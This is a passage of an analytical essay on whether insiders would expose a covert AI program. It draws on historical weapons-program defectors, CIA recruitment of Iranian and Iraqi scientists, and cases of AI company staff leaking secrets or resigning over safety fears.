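Mirzayanov is the best example of an insider who objected on moral grounds without an earlier grievance. Chang and Pasechnik come close, since both had successful careers and no reported quarrel with their employers. So insiders do not seem to need a grudge for conscience or fear to move them. The evidence is thin, because journalists who admire a dissident may not look for a grudge, and Pasechnik may well have resented the officials who misled him.

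These insiders had a safe way out more consistently than they had a grievance. Vanunu, Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all left their countries before they disclosed anything, although Vanunu's safety lasted only a few weeks. Chang informed from inside Taiwan, but he had the backing of the CIA, which rescued him. Only Mirzayanov spoke while living under the government he accused and without a foreign protector. He did so in a brief period when Moscow newspapers would print such a story, whereas ten years earlier a Soviet editor would have handed his article to the KGB. The security police released him after eleven days.

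The table, like the whistleblower samples, omits anyone the police caught before he could tell an outsider, so this pattern doesn't prove that insiders need a way out. But a covert AI program that kept its staff from travelling, in a country without a free press, would remove the conditions under which almost all of these men acted.

Rank also affected where insiders took their secrets. Chang, Pasechnik and Alibek were directors or deputy directors and Kamel was a minister, and each went to a foreign government or the UN. The technician and the institute chemist went to newspapers. Senior staff know enough to interest an intelligence service and have more chances to meet its officers. Compartmentation cannot keep secrets from such people, and at Dimona it did not even stop Vanunu, who got a key to the one underground level closed to him.

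### How many kept quiet, and for how long

Each program's years of silence run from its start, or from when the government began hiding it, to the first known exposure by an insider.

| Program | Staff | Years before an insider spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear | 2,700 at Dimona, 150 of them in the plutonium plant | About 20 (mid-1960s to 1986) |
| Taiwanese nuclear | No reliable count | About 15 (1967 to early 1980s) |
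| Soviet biological | About 70,000 at most | 16 (1973 to 1989) |
| Soviet chemical (Novichok) | No reliable count | About 20 (early 1970s to 1991) |
| Iraqi banned weapons | No reliable count | 4 (1991 to 1995) |

The staff figures for the Soviet biological program all come from Alibek, and they don't quite agree. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites him for a total of about 70,000, including 40,000 at Biopreparat and 15,000 at five military institutes. He told Congress that Biopreparat had 32,000 employees, over half of the program, which would put the total below 64,000. The total was also a peak, so the average over the 16 years must have been lower. Pasechnik's institute, for example, was still struggling to get staff and a building in the late 1970s.

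Far fewer people than that understood the secret. About 9,000 of Biopreparat's 40,000 staff were scientists and engineers. If the same share held across the whole program, about 16,000 people had technical jobs. That seems a fair upper limit for the number who could have given outsiders a convincing account. The lower limit might be near 1,000, if only twenty or so senior people at each of some 50 sites knew what the work was for. Pasechnik himself learned this only slowly, which makes a low figure plausible.

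The 150 people at Dimona were the staff at any one time. If a typical employee stayed for nine years, as Vanunu did, roughly 330 people passed through the plant in 20 years. Others made lithium and uranium parts in neighbouring buildings, and the warheads went to a separate factory for assembly. Several hundred people therefore knew enough to expose Israel's arsenal, but only Vanunu did. The American government already knew a good deal, since a US Army colonel had photographed a cloud from the reactor in 1965, giving the CIA its first concrete evidence that the reactor was running.

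These periods of silence may have been shorter than they appear, because intelligence services do not announce their sources. Chang's name is public because the Americans had to get him out of Taiwan. If he had reported more vaguely and retired there, the program would appear to have had no informant. Other agents may have done that, in Taiwan before 1974 or in the Soviet Union before 1989.

The larger gap is in the table's list of programs, which includes only those that an insider exposed. Some programs whose staff kept quiet are known for other reasons. South Africa built and dismantled six nuclear bombs before its president announced this in 1993, and no staff member is known to have gone public first. Others may still be secret. Anyone who calculates a yearly chance of disclosure from these numbers alone will therefore overestimate it. Even in the largest case, the figure depends on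 very few people. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, the Soviet silence would have lasted 19 years instead of 16, until Alibek left in 1992.

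## What governments have offered and threatened

Almost all the insiders who exposed secret weapons programs had left their country or found a foreign protector before they spoke. Intelligence services sometimes offer both escape and protection, and the terms of their offers show which motives they think will work. This evidence is limited because the officials who describe such operations usually speak anonymously or have a reputation to defend, and services rarely disclose how many people refused.

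### Scientists in Iran's nuclear program

In 2005 the CIA began trying to persuade important people in Iran's nuclear program to defect, an effort its officers called "the Brain Drain", the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* (2007). The officers listed dozens of people whose loss would do most to slow the work, whether or not they seemed unhappy. The rewards could include a home in another country and financial support for life. After two years, fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected, and none of them could describe the whole program. A former official claimed that the departures had still slowed the program, though he accepted that Iran had replacements.

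If the list held at least 24 names, at most about a fifth of the people on it defected. The CIA may never have reached the others, so they did not necessarily refuse. It approached people through chains of intermediaries, each of whom it had to vet. White House officials wanted to spread word of the offer widely through Iranian networks, but the CIA resisted because it feared alerting Iran's intelligence service.

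In 2026 David Kirkpatrick of the New Yorker published a harsher account, based largely on interviews with Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* carries long extracts. Chalker usually had about ten minutes to offer a scientist and his family a comfortable life in the United States and tell him that he would be assassinated if he refused. The threat was believable because Israel was already killing Iranian scientists. Kirkpatrick found no evidence that the United States had killed any, but a former senior official told him it mattered only that the scientists believed the threat.

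Three-quarters of the scientists Chalker approached agreed to cooperate. This figure is unusually valuable because few others on espionage count refusals as well as agreements. But it covers only one officer's approaches, and SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* points out that Chalker was talking to repair his reputation after a damaging lawsuit. SpyTalk still thinks Kirkpatrick corroborated the main story.

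Chalker's success is compatible with the view of Burkett, Charney and Irvin that coercion is a poor way to recruit, because their objection concerns spies who go on working under threat. A scientist who leaves for good has escaped the danger, and no handler needs to control him for years. An international inspectorate could not threaten anyone with death, so Chalker's figure is weak evidence of how many people would accept an offer of safety alone.

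One scientist, code-named Ejection, at first thought that Chalker worked for Mossad. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of Kirkpatrick's article, he changed his mind after a chance meeting inside Iran with a relative of an earlier defector. The relative confirmed that the recruits were alive and protected in America. Under RASCLS this would count as social proof, but the scientist already had strong reasons to accept and lacked only evidence that the offer was real.

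The CIA then changed its plan and asked Ejection to go back into Iran, because he had access to the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. A service that wants more from a source has a reason to delay the escape it promised. AI inspectors would face the same temptation with a well-placed engineer. If they delayed her escape and her colleagues found out, the next engineer would have good reason to distrust the same offer.

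The scientists also had no control over how the Americans used their information. The Pentagon built life-size underground replicas of Iranian facilities based on what defectors told it, and the Air Force used the replicas to plan bombing raids. An engineer who wants a covert AI program stopped might still keep quiet if she thought her report would lead to an attack on a building where her friends work.

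ProPublica reported that the CIA also spent millions of dollars staging scientific conferences outside Iran, where officers could approach scientists individually and press them to defect. In one encounter it described, a CIA agent talked to a scientist in a hotel while the scientist's guards slept. The agent knew from earlier defections that the scientist would first wonder what would happen to his family and how the CIA would protect him, and then where he would live and how he would support himself.

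### Shahram Amiri goes home

Shahram Amiri, a nuclear researcher at a Tehran university linked to the defence ministry, disappeared in 2009 during a pilgrimage to Mecca and later surfaced in the United States. American officials said that he had come voluntarily and that the CIA had paid him $5 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Iran put nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri to death?* Amiri said the CIA had kidnapped him.

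He flew back to Tehran in July 2010 and received a hero's welcome. The authorities later arrested him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist*. Iran hanged him in August 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that a judiciary spokesman said he had given "vital information about the country to the enemy".

Amiri's family told an Iranian news site that they "had been taken hostage" a month before he came back, according to IBTimes UK's *Executed scientist was under 'psychological pressure' to reveal Iran's nuclear secrets*. If that is true, $5 million and American protection did not outweigh the danger to the people he had left behind. Amiri's own account, that the CIA had kidnapped him, would also explain his return, but a willing defector who hoped for mercy in Tehran would have had to say the same. Other explanations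 are possible too.

Amiri was probably a minor figure. Sadjadpour (2010), an Iran specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, doubted he had much to reveal, because the nuclear program was so compartmentalized. Sadjadpour also thought thousands of people like Amiri could be lured abroad. He gave no basis for that number, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the handful known to have left. This gap suggests discontent with the government was common in Iran and a workable escape was rare.

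### The Iraqi scientists who said there was nothing

In 2002 the CIA wanted to know whether Saddam Hussein still had secret weapons programs. Charlie Allen, an agency veteran, proposed reaching Iraqi weapons scientists through their relatives, and the CIA listed 30 scientists with family in the United States. AFP's *The CIA operation that should have prevented the Iraq war* (2008) tells the story of one of them, the engineer Saad Tawfiq.

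Tawfiq's sister Sawsan, a doctor living in Ohio, agreed to go to help rid Iraq of a tyrant. She flew to Baghdad in September 2002 with a CIA questionnaire she had disguised as sketches and crosswords. They talked at night in the family garden, and Tawfiq answered no to all 20 main questions. He told her that Iraq had nothing left, and he later said that Saddam had ordered the programs dismantled in 1995, after Kamel's defection. Sawsan reported his answers in full, and the CIA told her that her brother was lying. Five months later Tawfiq wept as he watched Colin Powell describe Iraqi germ laboratories to the UN Security Council.

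About 30 relatives made such trips, and all reported that Iraq had abandoned the programs, according to a book by the reporter James Risen, as summarised by the Associated Press in The New York Sun's *Risen*. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the region, told AFP that the scientists' answers had little effect because other evidence seemed to contradict them. American officials were also relying on Curveball's invented account of germ trucks at the time.

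The 30 scientists' consistent denials should have weakened the case for an Iraqi program more than they did. An analyst who expects scientists to deny a program whether or not it exists will learn nothing from their denials. But suppose the program existed, all 30 scientists knew about it, and each had an independent one in ten chance of admitting it to a visiting sister or brother. The chance that all 30 would deny it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The real figure would be higher if Iraq had hidden the program from some of them, or if fear of the secret police had silenced them all.

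AI inspectors would face this problem often, since most of the staff they interview would probably say nothing is wrong. They would have to decide beforehand how many denials, and from staff in which jobs, would count as evidence that a site is clean. Otherwise they might believe only the witnesses who confirm their suspicions. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied doubted that anyone would act on their reports, and Tawfiq's experience shows that such doubts can be justified even when the listener has asked for the information.

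Tawfiq took a great risk without any recorded offer of money or escape. He spoke because his sister asked him, and unlike Ejection, he knew which government was behind the question. His sister was someone he could trust, though family ties may also have drawn Amiri back to his death. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iranian scientist defects* cites an ABC report that the CIA had spent more than a decade trying to recruit Iranian scientists and officials through relatives in the United States, with hundreds of interviews, many in Los Angeles.

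### Videos for discontented officials

The CIA also appeals to strangers in public. It began publishing recruitment videos in Russian in 2023, and in May 2025 it released videos in Mandarin about fictional officials of the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2026 it added one about a mid-level army officer, described in the CNN report *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026). The officer watches his leaders remove capable men and concludes that anyone with leadership ability will be next. The narrator also says, "I cannot allow these madmen to shape my daughter's future world."

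The theme was topical because President Xi Jinping had removed China's top general a few weeks earlier, and the authorities had investigated or ousted more than 20 senior military officials since 2023. According to Newsbeast's Greek report *Η CIA θέλει να στρατολογήσει δυσαρεστημένους Κινέζους αξιωματικούς μέσω βίντεο στο Youtube*, the accompanying text also invited people who work in science or advanced technology to make contact. That would include AI researchers.

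The officer's motives are injustice, a career blocked by corruption, and fear for his family. PERSEREC's coders would probably record the first two as disgruntlement, but they have no heading for the third. The video does not seem to mention money, and neither did an earlier appeal in January 2026, according to Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China*. In private, though, the CIA offered Iranians lifetime support, and its officials said it paid Amiri millions. The men in Project Slammer did not think of themselves as bad people when they decided to spy, and a video that offered cash would make it harder for a viewer to see himself as a patriot. Leaving out money therefore shows what the CIA thinks people want to believe about themselves, and is poor evidence that the CIA considers money a weak motive.

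The CIA says that the videos work. An official told CBS News that they had "inspired new sources" and that more and more people with knowledge of China were volunteering (*CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*). He gave no figures, and argued that the agency would not keep releasing videos if they failed. This argument is weak, because a video costs little and might be worth releasing just to make Beijing distrust its own officers, even if it recruited nobody. The Washington Times (2026) reported more than 100 million views on YouTube by March, based on a count by a critic of the Communist Party. China blocks YouTube, so many of those viewers were probably elsewhere, and views don't measure recruitment in any case.

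### AI companies as targets

In September 2026 CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that competition with China requires new intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is now in the private sector, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, reports that he included Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology among these targets. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of using the logic of bandits.

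The next month David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, went further. In *Foreign Affairs* he called for an end to President Obama's 2014 rule against spying on foreign firms to give American companies a commercial advantage. He would limit such spying to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his proposal in *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026).

If Washington adopted this policy, a Chinese engineer who reported a covert AI program to the Americans would find it harder to believe she was protecting the world. Her information might go to a rival company, and her government could more easily present her as a thief. The policy would make an international inspectorate more attractive to her, but it might also lead Beijing to suspect that inspectors were collecting secrets for American firms.

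In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) considers how AI will change recruitment. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, thinks the four MICE motives still apply, but that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about their work. He expects some to respond to the idea that the West must win the AI race against China. Others care much more about the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and he expects them to want assurance that only the United States can develop it carefully.

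Mulligan cites no cases or surveys for this, so it is one practitioner's judgment. He describes someone close to the alarmed engineer treaty drafters hope for, but the assurance he proposes may not persuade her. An engineer who fears all advanced AI has little reason to help one side build it faster. She would have more reason to help an inspectorate that could stop every side's program.

He also expects informants to become harder to trust, because AI makes it easy to invent a career, colleagues and a stream of plausible reports, and to forge supporting photographs and documents. Curveball did not have these tools. Mulligan writes that most people who walk in and offer secrets are already unhelpful, deranged or dishonest, although some of the most valuable agents also began by walking in. More convincing fakes would give inspectors another reason to prefer evidence they can test on site.

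China's suspected recruitment efforts rely on money. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms that had advertised to current and former American officials. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox* describes how recruiters first paid for reports based on public material and later asked for inside information. Tai Shen Kuo had approached Gregg Bergersen in much the same way. A CNN investigation found more firms resembling those the FBI had identified. Nobody has published a count of the officials who handed over secrets.

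### Making it harder to leave or talk

Starting in 2010, Chinese counterintelligence broke up the CIA's network in China over about two years. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the authorities had killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources, imprisoned others, and shot one in the courtyard of a government building in front of his colleagues. CIA officials now say they have made progress rebuilding the network, CNN reported, but it has taken years. A disaffected official would have felt the same about his government after these losses, but he had good reason to doubt that the Americans could protect him.

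Governments can also act before anyone makes contact. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, faced travel restrictions. In October 2026, according to Guancha, China proposed export limits on 14 technologies in fields that include AI, and rules to protect trade secrets from foreigners.

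A travel limit blocks the route that most of the weapons insiders took. It also makes it easier to punish a researcher, or her family if she gets out alone. The draft AI treaty's promise of asylum for relatives would help only if the relatives could travel too. Staff who can't leave would benefit more from being able to talk to inspectors in their own country without anyone knowing who had spoken, as the compulsory visits are meant to allow.

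The effect of safety is hard to separate from the strength of the motive, because nobody has measured how discontented the people who stayed silent were. Ejection's case comes closest to separating them, since the threat and the offer stayed the same and he accepted once he had evidence that earlier recruits were safe. This is a single case, though, and it comes from one officer's account. Tawfiq spoke without such assurance, but he was speaking to his sister, and other people may take similar risks for someone they trust. If safety matters as much as Ejection's case suggests, an inspectorate's treatment of its first few informants would affect how many others came forward. The inspectorate would also need a way to let staff inside a covert program learn that those informants were safe without revealing where they had gone.

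## What AI company staff have done with secrets and objections

A covert AI program would hire from much the same pool of people as AI companies, whose staff already hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. A few have taken secrets for their own advantage or are accused of doing so. Many more have publicly objected to what their employers are building, and nearly all of them did so without revealing company secrets.

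### Taking secrets to a new venture

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors eventually said he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

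Around June 2022, Ding was in talks with a young Chinese company about becoming its chief technology officer. By December he was joining its investor meetings, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which claimed he had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

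In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, although the standard range ended at six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

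Prosecutors thought that Ding meant to help China. The US Department of Justice pointed to his application for a Chinese talent program, in which he promised to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards. But he applied months after the uploads stopped, and anyone who asks a government for money has reason to sound patriotic. Chhabria ruled that a rational jury could not be sure Ding had known or intended, while he was copying, that the Chinese government would benefit. The ruling leaves open whether he felt some loyalty to China, but a founder's ambition is enough to explain his conduct, since the files were what Zhisuan needed. Money and status are hard to separate in his case, because a company of his own could bring him both.

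The case against Xuechen Li still rests on allegations. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Li, one of its first engineers, in August 2025, claiming that he had taken secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, quit three days later, and then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that he never worked there. CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that a judge permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything. If xAI's account is right, Li already had about $7 million, so he more likely took the secrets to have something to offer his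 next employer than because he needed money.

Even less is certain about Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors say he planted it, and Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that he had no permission to use the room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join a Saudi AI initiative. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that he was also applying to a Saudi leadership program and that the Saudi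 consulate offered to pay his whole bond.

Investigators say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI. Prosecutors quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* said he seems to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by subject. Yet they charged him only with intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though one of them later told the court that his computer held trade-secret material. The judge who released him on bond said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected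 of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to start in January 2027. The contacts in Riyadh would fit a wish for status at home, but also an ordinary expatriate's plan to go back.

People who take secrets for gain are unlikely to help inspectors, because a secret is worth more when only one buyer or company has it. But someone who sells his experience has to describe it. Readers of Ding's document could learn roughly how large a system Google had. An engineer who left a covert AI program and pitched investors in the same way would reveal that a large cluster existed, and an intelligence service could hear of it from one of the investors.

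### Pay, equity and the price of a secret

Leading AI companies pay their technical staff largely in equity (shares or rights to shares), which "vests", or becomes the employee's to keep, over time. Alfozan had a salary of $385,000 and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined, according to CBS News. If the grant vested evenly over four years, as is common, his pay came to about $935,000 a year.

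High pay makes bribes more expensive. Moscow paid Aldrich Ames about $300,000 a year on average, more than four times his CIA salary. A foreign service would have to pay an engineer on Alfozan's terms about $4 million a year to match that multiple. The $5,000 that Brian Orr took for two thumb drives of satellite network data would be less than two working days' pay for such an engineer. But $4 million is still a small sum for a state that spends billions on AI, so high pay doesn't rule out bribery. It also doesn't protect against offers of something other than money. According to prosecutors, the royal told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, which is an appeal to his importance and his origins.

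Equity also makes speaking up more costly, but the cost depends on how a person speaks. Roughly:

*expected loss = chance that the employer identifies her × (unvested equity + other penalties)*

Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares. If she resigns in protest, she loses all of it. If she reports anonymously and has a one in ten chance of being discovered, her expected loss is $200,000 in shares plus a tenth of any other penalty her employer or government would impose. Someone who secretly sells information faces similar expected losses but also gets paid. Unvested equity therefore discourages open protest much more than confidential reporting, provided the reports stay confidential.

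Equity can also keep a disaffected person at the company. Prosecutors say that Alfozan agreed to join the Saudi project but would not leave until his stock vested. If they are right, the equity delayed his departure and prolonged his access.

Vested shares create a different problem. An employee keeps them if she leaves, but they may lose much of their value if her report shuts down the company's main project. In a covert program run by a company, several hundred colleagues could have most of their savings in shares that exposure would ruin. A financial reward for whistleblowers would have to compete with these losses. Staff who can sell their shares avoid the problem, so the leaders of such a program have a reason to restrict sales. A government laboratory would probably have no shares to give and would rely more on punishment.

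### Objecting in the open

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released former employees from the promise, so others had evidently signed it.

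In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

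Six of the letter's thirteen signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had more than 1,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in 200 signed, even though the letter revealed no secrets. The next month the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The complaint, which concerned employment contracts, was whistleblowing in the strict sense.

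*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, attracted more than 1,100 signatories, compared with thirteen for *A Right to Warn*. The totals aren't quite comparable, because each person attracts less attention on a longer list, and signing the two letters committed people to different things. In judging who would expose a covert program, the signatories who still had access to a company's systems matter more than the total.

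Jacob Coxon went further than signing a letter and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that none of his equity had vested. He would have had to stay two more months. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the thread announcing his departure, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he accused both companies of racing irresponsibly toward AI that improves itself. He said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press.

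Coxon says he quit Anthropic before his equity vested, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He had no particular wrongdoing to report. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried about where the competition was leading. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he disclosed his colleagues' opinions and none of the company's technical secrets.

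Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, agreed with Coxon the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly backed parts of Coxon's account, and that such resignations are not uncommon in the industry. Anthropic's own leaders talk about extinction, so an employee can do the same without breaking any rule.

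Objections inside a company may be riskier. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### Breaking confidentiality for a cause

Very few named employees of AI companies have revealed confidential material because they thought the public or the world needed it. Kokotajlo did so once, on a small scale. He told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first and confirmed it after the article appeared.

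Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to classify because neither his account nor OpenAI's describes him as trying to expose the company. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed anything sensitive from a brainstorming document about safety and security, then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, which he believed contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

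Named cases understate how much gets out, because reporters who cover AI companies regularly rely on anonymous employees. Some talk out of conscience, others to win an internal argument or do a friend a favour, and readers cannot tell which. Still, many employees can keep the same secret for a long time. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff at a company meeting that a hacker had got into an internal discussion forum. The public learned of it about fifteen months later, when the New York Times published an account from two unnamed people. A large part of the staff had known, and talking to a reporter would have been much less dangerous than exposing a state's secret program.

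Google engineer Blake Lemoine broke confidentiality because he believed that an AI model was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings. No list of motives for spying includes this reason. He came to this belief in 2022 about LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, which he tested for biased or hateful output. He sent Google's executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, and they dismissed the claim. He tried to find the model a lawyer and contacted congressional staff. In June, after Google had put him on leave, he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and the Washington Post reported his story. Google fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

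Lemoine was unusual because he thought he was acting on behalf of the AI his employer had built. An analyst using MICE would have to class his motive as ideology, and a PERSEREC coder would probably choose divided loyalties, but neither label captures this. A Los Alamos scientist could fear the bomb or want another country to have it, but sympathy for the bomb itself was not a possible motive.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion. If Google's account of its own staff is accurate, the belief was rare even among people who used the model regularly, though someone who agreed with him might have kept quiet after seeing what happened. Today's models converse far better than LaMDA did, so more staff might now come to share the belief. But an Anthropic employee with Lemoine's worry can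 now raise it with a colleague who studies the question, because the company has employed a researcher since 2024 to study whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

In a covert program there might be no such colleague. An engineer on a closed site could spend more hours talking to the model than to anyone outside her team, and if she came to think it was suffering, she would have a reason to act that had nothing to do with treaties. A transcript showing abilities beyond those of any declared model would be useful evidence, whatever she believed about the model's feelings, but inspectors might dismiss her as a crank, as many people dismissed Lemoine.

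### Does fear of catastrophe make insiders talk?

| Person | Conduct | Likely motive | Route | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Copied Google's files for a start-up | Money and status | Theft for private use | Theft convictions stand, under appeal |
| Li | Allegedly took xAI's files | A new job, if true | Theft for private use | No verdict; he denies it |
| Alfozan | Allegedly recorded OpenAI meetings | Unknown | Unknown | No verdict; he denies it |
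| Aschenbrenner | Shared a planning document | Wanted comments on safety | Private sharing | Sensitivity in dispute |
| Lemoine | Published conversations with LaMDA | Belief that the model was sentient | Leak | He did so openly |
| Kokotajlo | Gave up a claim to his equity, later described an unapproved test | Fear of AI catastrophe | Resignation, then a leak | Microsoft confirmed the test |
| Coxon | Resigned and warned the public | Fear of AI catastrophe | Resignation | Public statements |

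Scher and colleagues expect that staff of a secret program who fear superintelligence will report the program if reporting is safe enough. The conduct of AI staff supports part of this. The fear is sincere, since Kokotajlo and Coxon were willing to lose money over it, and senior people feel it too. But most people who feel it talk about the danger in general terms or leave, and the two men in the table whom it moved most revealed almost nothing secret.

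Staff at AI companies may have had little to reveal. The companies say publicly that they are trying to build superhuman AI, so someone alarmed by that has no secret to disclose. A covert program's existence would itself be secret, and one sentence could expose it. An agreement would also make the work illegal, whereas *A Right to Warn* says its signatories had no such law to rely on. The rarity of leaks for reasons of conscience at ordinary companies is therefore weak evidence that they would be rare in a covert program.

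Other evidence counts more heavily against the treaty drafters, most directly Coxon's explanation of why alarmed people keep working. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in the risk. People at Anthropic, he says, understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his argument: researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster. Coxon considers the industry's fear of OpenAI and China excessive. But if that fear can keep frightened people working at a company they are free to leave, it should be at least as strong inside a government project that exists to stay ahead of an enemy.

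Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo left the same company in the same month, both convinced that AI might soon surpass humans and both afraid of the result, but they responded in opposite ways. Kokotajlo asked for more openness. Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that described superintelligence as a grave danger and also argued that the United States had to reach it before China. He expected the government to take over the work and wanted it under much tighter security, so he might have been a reliable recruit for a secret national program.

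The leaders of a covert program could exclude anyone who had resigned in protest or signed an open letter. Open letters make this easy because they publish the names of everyone who didn't sign anonymously. Even without screening, many of the most worried people would never apply. Each resignation over safety also removes a potential witness from the company. Public dissent may therefore leave the remaining staff less likely to object.

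Resignation competes with disclosure in another way. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to stay and fight to change it. An AI researcher in California can quit, explain why, and find other work. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, said safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Leaving clears a person's conscience with moderate sacrifice, and she does not have to break a promise.

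A covert program probably would not let staff resign and publicly explain why. Some of the people who would have resigned from a company might then tell someone about the program. Others would withdraw quietly by transferring to harmless work, taking long sick leave, or doing the job badly. Nobody has evidence on how many would do each. The Soviet precedent is discouraging. Scientists there could not simply leave and publish an explanation either, and very few of the thousands who understood Biopreparat's purpose ever told outsiders.

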